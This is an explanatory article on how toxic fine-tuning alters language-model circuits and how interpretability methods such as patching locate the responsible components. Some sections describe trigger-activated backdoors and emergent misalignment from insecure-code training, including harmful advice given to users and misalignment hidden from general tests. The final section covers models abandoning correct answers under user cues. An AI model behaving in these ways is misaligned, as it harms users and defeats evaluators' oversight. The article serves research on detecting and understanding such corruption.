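# How toxic fine-tuning changes a language model's internal circuits, and which components carry the corruption

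## Model components, circuits and the kinds of toxic fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task or a style of answering, and a few thousand examples can be enough. Training on corrupted, poisoned or harmful examples, which researchers call toxic fine-tuning, can teach the model unwanted behaviour along with the task. Each part of the original model, from before this training, has a counterpart in the corrupted model, from after it. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations, provides methods for comparing these counterparts and finding which of them produce the new behaviour.

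In this literature, "toxic" fine-tuning means fine-tuning that corrupts the model, and the training text need not be abusive or even unpleasant. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, use the term for training on sentences such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark", where the correct last word was "Rebecca".

### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Much of the detailed research on their internals uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has only 12 layers, with 12 attention heads in each.

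A transformer first converts each token into a vector, in GPT-2 small a list of 768 numbers. This vector opens the residual stream at the token's position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Each layer has an attention part and a part called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and they add their results in turn:

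$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part of that layer has written to it. Follow the equation back to the first layer and the final stream turns out to be a plain sum, the starting vector plus everything that any head or MLP layer has written. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts that sum into logits. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the whole, each logit is therefore also a sum, with one term per component. (A component is any part of the network that researchers can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.)

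That term captures only the component's direct contribution. A head in layer 3 may have no direct effect on the logits and still matter a great deal, because a head in layer 8 uses its output.

MLP layers process each position separately. They multiply the stream by one matrix, apply a non-linear function, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The intermediate values are the activations of the layer's neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, one that detects a pattern in the stream and one that the neuron adds to the stream when the pattern is present. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so researchers often look instead for features, which are interpretable directions in the space of activations.

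Attention heads move information from one position to another. The heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, which is why one can remove or replace a single head and leave its neighbours alone. Elhage and colleagues split a head's work into two separable halves. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ sets where the head looks, by scoring how well each earlier position matches the current one. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ sets what the head writes, given the place where it looks. For position $i$ and the positions $j$ up to and including it:

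$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The $x$ vectors are the residual stream at each position, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's internal dimension, and the attention weights $A_{ij}$ for each position sum to 1.

Fine-tuning can damage either half of an attention head. The head may still attend to the right word but write the wrong information about it, or it may attend to the wrong word and copy it correctly. A change in an earlier layer can also redirect a head whose own weights have not changed, because the $x$ vectors come from the residual stream.

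### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers in matrices like those above, to raise the probability the model assigns to each next token in the training examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The update is therefore as large as the model, so it takes a lot of storage and is hard to interpret.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common cheaper method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original matrix $W_0$ and trained two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product they added to it:

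$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The scaling constant $\alpha$ is fixed. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 4, training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of the 589,824 adjusted in full fine-tuning. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using rank 4 and updating only the query and value matrices shrank the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the developer can merge $BA$ into the weights, and the merged model runs at the same speed as the original.

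LoRA makes it easier to compare an original model with a corrupted one, because the whole change in weights is held in a few small matrices and subtracting it restores the original. But LoRA also limits in advance which weights can change. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and froze the MLP layers. In a corrupted model made this way, the MLP weights are unchanged because of the training set-up, so they give no evidence about where the damage lies. The outputs of those MLP layers may still differ greatly, since the attention heads before them now add different outputs to the residual stream.

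### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for most of a model's performance on one task. The standard example is completing sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" (from Chhabra and colleagues), where the next word should be "Rebecca", the indirect object. A simple procedure for finding it is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from the logits, altering one path between components at a time, and found 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads that together carry out roughly this procedure.

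Duplicate-token heads at the second "Mark" attend to the first "Mark" and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Two other types of head produce the same result indirectly. At the word "and", a previous-token head attends one step back and records that the preceding token was "Mark". An induction head at the second "Mark" then uses that record to attend to "and", which gives it a pointer to the first mention. In ordinary text, induction heads continue repeated sequences, since whatever followed "Mark" last time is likely to follow it again, and Wang and colleagues were surprised to see them used for their pointers here.

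The information now has to reach the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. S-inhibition heads, named for the subject "S" that they suppress, attend from the final "to" back to the second "Mark". Their output at "to" carries both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and it changes the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to either "Mark". When Wang and colleagues varied the two signals separately, position had more than twice the effect of identity.

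Name mover heads act last. At "to", they attend to the names in the sentence, mostly to "Rebecca" because of the inhibition, and copy the name they attend to into the output. To confirm this copying, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through each head's output-value matrix and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

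Negative name mover heads attend to the same positions as the name movers but lower the score of the name there. It is not clear why a model learns this, but Wang and colleagues speculate that it makes the model less confident, which reduces the training penalty for confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads do little of the copying until the name movers are disabled. When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once (here, by replacing each head's output with an average), the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, far less than they expected, because other heads took over the copying. They classified the eight strongest of these heads as backup name movers. Four of the eight closely resemble name movers, while the others behave differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

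The table lists each head by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Chhabra and colleagues write the same head as L9H6.

| Head type | Heads | Looks from | Looks mainly at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "Mark" | first "Mark" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "Mark" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "Mark" | "and" |
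| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "Mark" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Rebecca" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Rebecca" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies by head |

The usual measure of success on this task is the logit difference, the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one:

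$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{"Rebecca"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"Mark"})$$

A positive value means that the model gives "Rebecca" a higher probability than "Mark", a negative value means the reverse, and zero means that the two names are equally probable. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 such sentences. Because softmax is exponential, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

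The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure the probability of any other token. In the same experiment, the correct name's average probability was 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same kind of sentence. The two figures can both be right, because "Rebecca" can have a higher logit than "Mark" but a lower one than a word such as "the". This limitation matters more after toxic fine-tuning, because a model trained to end these sentences with "Stephanie" and a model that can no longer identify the correct name may both have a logit difference near zero.

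### Four kinds of toxic fine-tuning

The simplest damage is a wrong answer on one task. Chhabra and colleagues made two main corrupted versions of the indirect-object sentences, one ending in the subject's name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark") and one ending in a name not mentioned earlier ("Mark gave flowers to Stephanie"). This damage is relatively easy to study because the right answer is a single token and the circuit that used to produce it is already known, so researchers can use the logit difference to track the damage head by head.

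A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a single word. Without the trigger, the corrupted model behaves like the original, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs that produce the planted behaviour, and they need to measure it with and without the trigger.

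Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training on examples of compliance can undo this. The natural measure of weakened refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with.

Emergent misalignment is the strangest of the four because the harm spreads beyond the task the model was fine-tuned on. The term comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws that were not pointed out. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that a user who was bored try old medicines from the cabinet. On a selected set of such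 questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about half.

Emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusal, as Betley and colleagues found by comparing two kinds of fine-tuned model. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not show broad misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code mostly still refused explicit harmful requests, but gave unprompted harmful answers in other contexts. A component that explains lost refusal in one model may therefore not help explain emergent misalignment in another.

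The wording of the training data is a poor guide to the damage it does. In another of the same team's controls, the insecure code stayed identical but the user in each example asked for it, say for a class on security, and training on these examples did not cause broad misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training on number sequences from a model that was already misaligned. Even after numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187, were filtered out, training on the remaining harmless-looking sequences could still cause misalignment.

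The four kinds can overlap in one model. Betley and colleagues also produced models that had both emergent misalignment and a backdoor, since they were misaligned only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that diluting the harmful data, or fine-tuning afterwards on harmless data, hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the training examples. An investigator can therefore search for the cause of a behaviour with test prompts that never produce it.

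### Five meanings of "this component carries the corruption"

Claims to have found the responsible component are common, and the sentence "this head carries the corruption" can mean at least five things:

1. *Its weights changed most.* One compares the two models' weight matrices, without running either model.
2. *Its activations changed most.* One runs both models on the same input and compares what the component writes.
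3. *Restoring its original output removes the behaviour.* One runs the corrupted model and overwrites the component's output with the one from the original model.
4. *Inserting its corrupted output into the original model produces the behaviour.* This is the same operation in the other direction.
5. *Protecting it during training prevents the behaviour.* One repeats the toxic fine-tuning with the component's weights frozen.

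Restoration and insertion are forms of activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures how the output changes. Usually the other run uses the same model on a different input. Here it uses a different version of the model on the same input, which is called cross-model patching.

An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose a network's logit difference on the sentence about Mark and Rebecca is +3 before fine-tuning, and the network answers "Mark" whenever the difference is below zero. Fine-tuning changes four heads, P, Q, R and S. None of them takes another's output as input, and none contributed to the logit difference before fine-tuning.

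| Head | Size of weight change | Size of output change on this sentence | New contribution to logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| R | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The total is now 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the corrupted model answers "Mark". R's weights changed most, but the change affects only how R handles digits, and the sentence has none. S's output changed most, but in a direction that affects neither the later layers nor the unembedding's output. Ranking heads by weight change puts R first, and ranking them by activation change puts S first, but neither head contributes to the wrong answer.

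Heads P and Q cause the corrupted answer by each lowering the total by 2, which takes it from 3 to −1. Restoring P's original output raises the total to 1, and the model answers "Rebecca" again. But inserting P's corrupted output into the original model only lowers the total from 3 to 1, so the answer stays "Rebecca". P passes the restoration test but fails the insertion test because it takes both heads to make the total negative. If each head instead lowers the total by 4 and nothing else changes, the results reverse. Inserting one head's corrupted output brings the original model's total to −1, so insertion succeeds. The corrupted model's total is now −5, and restoring one head raises it only to −1, so restoration fails.

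Whether freezing a component prevents the damage depends on what training changes instead. If the fine-tuning in the case with contributions of −2 is repeated with P frozen, the training examples still reward "Mark", and training can get the same result by pushing Q down to −4. Freezing P would therefore not have prevented the damage, even though restoring P repairs the finished model.

In real networks too, a component can produce the right answer without being necessary for it. The clearest case is the three name movers, which write the answer directly into the output, yet knocking out all of them hardly changes the model's preference. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a transformer in which restoring the keys and values of the second attention layer fully recovered one behaviour, although that layer wasn't necessary for it because the first layer had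 already written the answer into the residual stream. A successful restoration shows that a component *can* bring back the right answer, but a further test is needed to show that the model ordinarily relies on it.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on prompts whose worked examples pull the model towards a wrong label. Patching in the outputs of four heads from a matched prompt with correct labels undid 87.6% of the effect, but no single head was a bottleneck. Patching eight heads brought the recovery above 100%. Since recovery can exceed 100%, these percentages are not shares of a fixed whole, and subtracting 87.6 from 100 does not show how much of the mechanism is left to explain.

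Comparisons of activations are easy to run and common. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, and found that the shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts overlap to a moderate or high degree. This overlap is evidence that the narrow training and the broad misbehaviour have something in common inside the network. By itself it cannot show that the shared shift causes the misbehaviour, because activations can change without causing the behaviour, as in the example of head S.

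Protection is the hardest of the five claims to test because it requires training the model again, and the evidence for or against it is indirect. *Behemoth* (2026) compared the layers that activation patching marks as important for a fact with the layers where researchers can best change that fact. The two mostly matched for ROME, a method that edits a fact by rewriting one weight matrix, but not for fine-tuning. Training the last layers worked best for adding the new fact without harming the model's other answers, though patching had mostly marked other layers as important. If this also holds for toxic fine-tuning, training may still corrupt the model through other components when the ones that patching identifies are frozen.

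## Mapping a circuit before and after clean fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's circuits even when the data is correct. Attention heads write more strongly, more heads take part, and components start to depend on different inputs. An investigator who compares the corrupted model only with the original will count all these changes as damage. The first control is therefore a clean fine-tune, another copy of the original model trained the same way on correct examples. A change counts as corruption only if it doesn't also appear in the clean fine-tune.

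Chhabra and colleagues included this control in their study of GPT-2 small. The clean and corrupted datasets each had 6,360 sentences, and every run used the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size. The two main corrupted datasets differed from the clean one only in the last name of each sentence. If a head changes in the same way after clean and corrupted fine-tuning, training on this kind of sentence is enough to explain the change, even without the wrong names.

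### Finding the circuit by patching

To compare circuits, one has to find the circuit in each model separately. Most methods do this by comparing two runs of the same model, one on an ordinary sentence and one on a contrast sentence that lacks the information the task needs. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues made contrast sentences by putting in three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and no answer is right. (Many papers call the contrast run "corrupted", which has nothing to do with a corrupted model.)

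In activation patching, the investigator takes a component's output $e'$ from the contrast sentence and puts it in place of the usual output $e$ on the ordinary sentence $x$. The effect is the change in a metric $L$, usually the logit difference:

$$\text{effect} = \left|\,L(x \mid e \leftarrow e') - L(x)\,\right|$$

The result is a directly measured causal effect, but it doesn't show which path the effect takes through the model, because the overwritten output reaches every later layer. An early head may score highly only because a later head uses its output.

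Wang and colleagues addressed this problem with path patching, which overwrites a head's output only on its way to a chosen receiver and leaves the other attention heads in between unchanged. They first used the logits as the receiver and found the name movers, which sharply lowered the logit difference when patched, and the negative name movers, which raised it. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Patching paths to those heads' values led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads. At each step they also checked what the new heads attended to. The method gives a detailed map of which heads affect which, but it requires a run for every pair of head and receiver and much human judgement.

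One then has to run the proposed circuit alone, with everything else removed. To remove the other components, Wang and colleagues replaced each one's output with its average over contrast sentences, a method called mean ablation. An average over ordinary sentences would have kept the information that some name is repeated. They found the results of zero ablation, which sets the outputs to zero, noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant.

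### Faster methods for larger models

Testing connections one at a time becomes too slow in large models. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million edges in the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama-13B, where an edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every edge at once:

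$$\text{score} = \left|\,(e' - e)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\,\right|$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial e$ is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation moves away from its ordinary value. Multiplying it by the change from $e$ to $e'$ estimates how much a real patch would change the metric. Two forward passes give $e$ and $e'$ for all edges, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges. The investigator ranks the edges by score and keeps the top ones as the circuit. On two of three tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand, this method recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an older automated method that patches edges one by one.

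The speed comes from assuming that the metric changes linearly between $e$ and $e'$. Syed and colleagues checked this on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates matched the true effects rather poorly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large on average. Where the gradient is zero, the estimate is also zero, whatever the true effect. Suppose the metric is the square of a number that patching moves from 0 to 1. The true change is 1, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the score is 0 and the edge drops out of the circuit. This happens in practice with KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the unpatched model's, because the divergence is at its minimum before any patch.

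A later version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the gradient at $m$ points $e_k$ on the line between the two activations:

$$\text{score}_{\text{IG}} = \left|\,(e' - e)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right|_{e_k}\right|$$

In the squared-number example, the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 average 1.2, which is close enough to the true change of 1 to keep the edge. This method requires several gradient calculations instead of one, commonly five.

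The improvement matters because a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still not work. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced the integrated-gradients version, reports that on the indirect-object task, the smallest plain attribution circuit containing at least 90% of the hand-found components reproduced none of the model's performance when run alone. On a subject–verb agreement task, the plain method's circuit also did poorly, probably because it lacked one crucial edge from the input to the first MLP layer. The integrated-gradients circuit of the same size did well.

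Both versions score each edge as if all the others stayed in place, so they ignore interactions between edges. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning instead trains on/off switches for all edges together. On a varied set of indirect-object sentences, it found a circuit that had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's and matched the model's predictions equally well. For comparing an original and a fine-tuned model, a reasonable compromise is to shortlist edges with the fast scores and then test them with real patches. Syed and colleagues recommend much the same order, because running ACDC on the edges that survived their method gave better circuits than their method alone.

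### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model $M$, and $F(C)$ that of the circuit $C$ with everything outside it mean-ablated. Faithfulness is the distance between them:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small, the distance is 0.46, which is 13% of the whole model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance. Papers report faithfulness either as the distance, where lower is better, or as the percentage of performance reached, where higher is better.

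Faithfulness alone is a weak test. Imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the right answer. A researcher who finds only one of them gets perfect faithfulness and has missed half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are knocked out of both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this quantity should be small:

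$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the imagined model, let $K$ be the sub-circuit that the researcher found. Removing $K$ leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still answers correctly through the other half. The large difference between the two shows that the circuit omitted that half.

Minimality guards against padding. For each component $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other components such that, with $K$ already gone, removing $v$ makes a large difference:

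$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. A backup head may look useless until the heads that it backs up are gone.

The GPT-2 circuit did well on minimality: every head could be shown to affect the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The circuit also passed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets of heads or whole types of head. But when they searched for the worst case one head at a time, they found sets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. They also tried a smaller circuit with about half the heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, but knocking out whole types of head showed that it was incomplete.

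Chhabra and colleagues tested completeness only by removing whole types of head, which is an easier test than a worst-case search. Their circuits for both the original and fine-tuned models may therefore be missing heads that such a search would have found, which would make the comparison before and after training less reliable.

### Amplification in GPT-2 small

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on correct indirect-object sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and searched for the circuit again at several points. They also ran the original 26-head circuit inside each fine-tuned model. Subtracting the original circuit's logit difference from the new circuit's gives the contribution of the newly added heads. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows that contribution as a share of the new circuit's logit difference.

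| Epochs | Whole model | New circuit | From newly added heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 10% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 0.91 | 5% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 1.5% |

The logit difference tripled within three epochs and kept rising. The original model already preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, so most of the increase reflects greater confidence rather than better choices between the two names. At a difference of 11.56, the right name is about 100,000 times as probable as the wrong one, and further increases hardly affect the answer.

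Most of the increase came from heads that were already in the circuit. At epoch 3, the original heads alone gave 9.30, compared with 3.10 before training. The new heads supplied the remaining 2.2 of the 11.50 total, about a quarter of the increase. By epoch 100 they supplied only 0.41 of 26.65, although the circuit had grown. These shares are probably not exact, because GPT-2 small has heads that take over when others are removed, so leaving out the new heads may understate their contribution in the full model.

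Chhabra and colleagues call the whole effect amplification and trace it to three sources. First, some heads outside the original circuit begin to do jobs that heads inside it already did. Second, the existing heads do their own jobs more strongly. Name mover 9.9, for example, attends less to the repeated name and writes the correct one more strongly. Third, some backup name movers turn into regular ones. Head 10.10's direct contribution, for example, rose from 0.4 to 1.8 within three epochs. When the researchers inserted the fine-tuned heads' attention patterns into the original model, its logit difference rose, which supports the view that the heads had become better at the same job.

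The negative name movers also grew stronger and stayed strong through 100 epochs. This is surprising because these heads lower the score of the right name, and the model was trained only on right names. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads may exist to hedge against confident mistakes, but very few such mistakes were left after this training. Chhabra and colleagues point instead to self-repair, a network's tendency to compensate when one of its parts is removed. Negative name movers play a part in self-repair, and Chhabra and colleagues found that self-repair for head 9.9 also increased with fine-tuning. A stronger negative name mover is therefore not, by itself, a sign of corruption.

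Patching the MLP layers one at a time had no significant effect after clean training, except for the first layer. The same was true of the original model. This is only weak evidence that the later MLP layers matter little, because Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small can still do the task after losing any one of them, but not after losing them all. Clean training clearly amplified MLP layers on another task, in which the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43. After three clean epochs, the largest gaps that the MLP in layer 9 created between the scores of later and earlier years had grown from about 40 to about 140.

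The expected change also depends on the clean data. Chhabra and colleagues examined versions of GPT-2 small fine-tuned on general text. The logit difference on indirect-object sentences was 3.46 after training on Wikipedia articles, slightly below the original model's, but 4.5 after training on mathematical text and 5.39 after training on instructions. A clean control trained on Wikipedia would therefore be a poor baseline for a model corrupted through instruction data.

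### Enhanced circuits and thin wrappers

The idea that fine-tuning mostly strengthens what is already there is older than this experiment. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a model about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small. The prompts describe objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F") and then ask what one of the boxes contains. With path patching they found a circuit of 72 heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. They then ran the same 72 heads, unchanged, in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

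| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Original 72 heads alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. Prakash and colleagues concluded that the same circuit accounts for most of the performance in all four models. This holds for total accuracy, but less well for the improvement from fine-tuning. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, but by only 6 or 7 with the original heads alone. The rest of the gain depended on additional heads. New searches in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72.

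The circuit used the same method in every model, even with the additional heads. It found the position of the right object and then fetched the object from there. The researchers introduced cross-model patching by inserting the outputs of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) reached a related conclusion in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using much smaller networks whose training they controlled completely. One network learned to count the letter *a* in a string and was then fine-tuned to count *b*. The fine-tuning strings always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could take a shortcut by counting *a* and adding one. Afterwards, it seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*. But when fine-tuning had used a small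 learning rate, pruning only 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and made the network worse at counting *b*. The network had kept its old computation and added a small adjustment on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

Wrappers appeared only under certain conditions. If pretraining had already trained the network extensively to count *b*, the network used that ability instead of the shortcut. In a network compiled directly from a hand-written program, the attention pattern changed when the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. These experiments show that fine-tuning tends not to rebuild a mechanism when something already in the network is sufficient, but they don't rule out rebuilding.

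### Do the heads change, or the connections between them?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, explicitly disagree with this view. They point out that Prakash and Chhabra and their colleagues chose tasks that the models could already do, and argue that fine-tuning may work differently when a model initially performs badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of mathematics problem, including sums, sequences and least common multiples. At each of ten checkpoints, they extracted a circuit using integrated gradients, keeping 5% of the edges. To measure change, they counted the components (or edges) that entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, divided by the number in the first circuit, and averaged over the checkpoints.

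By this measure, edges changed two to three times as much as components on the three tasks Wang, Hu and colleagues compared. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The circuits reproduced most of the model's performance throughout, even before training, when the model got few answers right. The researchers then gave higher LoRA ranks to the layers whose edges changed most, which improved accuracy by an average of 2.46% over ordinary LoRA of similar size.

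The groups disagree partly because they counted different things. Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that most components stayed the same, so they agree with the earlier work about heads. Chhabra and colleagues listed heads by type, and Prakash and colleagues compared groups of heads, so neither would have noticed much rewiring inside a group. Edges are also bound to look less stable than heads, because a head with ten edges in the circuit can lose nine of them and still count as unchanged. A fixed cut-off makes edges look even less stable, because an edge just inside the top 5% can drop out after a tiny change in its score. A ratio of two or three is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the edges would vary between two equally good circuits of the same model.

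The choice of task may matter as well. Jain and colleagues' results give this some support, since their networks changed least when pretraining had already supplied something useful. The task about years gives it some support too. GPT-2 small already did that task well, and Chhabra and colleagues, using the same integrated-gradients method, described the fine-tuned circuit as similar to the original. But they did not base this on a count of edges like the one used for the mathematics problems. Applying one method and one cut-off to both kinds of task would cleanly separate the two explanations.

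Some evidence suggests that edges can shift even on problems a model could already solve. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared edge scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using only questions the model answered correctly both times. In most comparisons, training with the algorithms PPO and GRPO increased the average score and spread the scores over more edges. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had weaker and less consistent effects. These changes in edge strength across the whole network don't show that the models had new circuits, but they do suggest that task difficulty doesn't fully explain the shifts. It is safest to assume that a list of rewired edges means little until investigators have applied the same procedure to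 a clean fine-tune on a task of similar difficulty.

### A circuit that post-training tunes

The most recent evidence concerns an unwanted behaviour in larger models. Language models often give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, for instance by adding "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. Many researchers have blamed this on post-training, the stages of fine-tuning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tracked the attention heads responsible through those stages in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026).

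Gupta and colleagues tested four kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. In three of the five models, restoring the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the cue had changed. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Post-training did not create these heads. When the researchers copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for the heads into the assistant version, it followed cues about as often as before. Post-training may still have altered other weights that feed into the heads, so this result rules out only the copied weights as the source of the difference between the two versions.

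Fine-tuning did change when the model used the circuit. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no misleading cues. In chat format, it then followed such cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code brought the model close to that rate.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, strengthened the cues' effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B from just before and after this stage. For suggested answers, the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. In Tulu, swapping some of the random sets of layers used as controls had a similar effect, apparently because those sets included a layer with an important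 head from the same circuit. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model that excluded the circuit's layers, and none of these swaps closed more than 30% of the gap.

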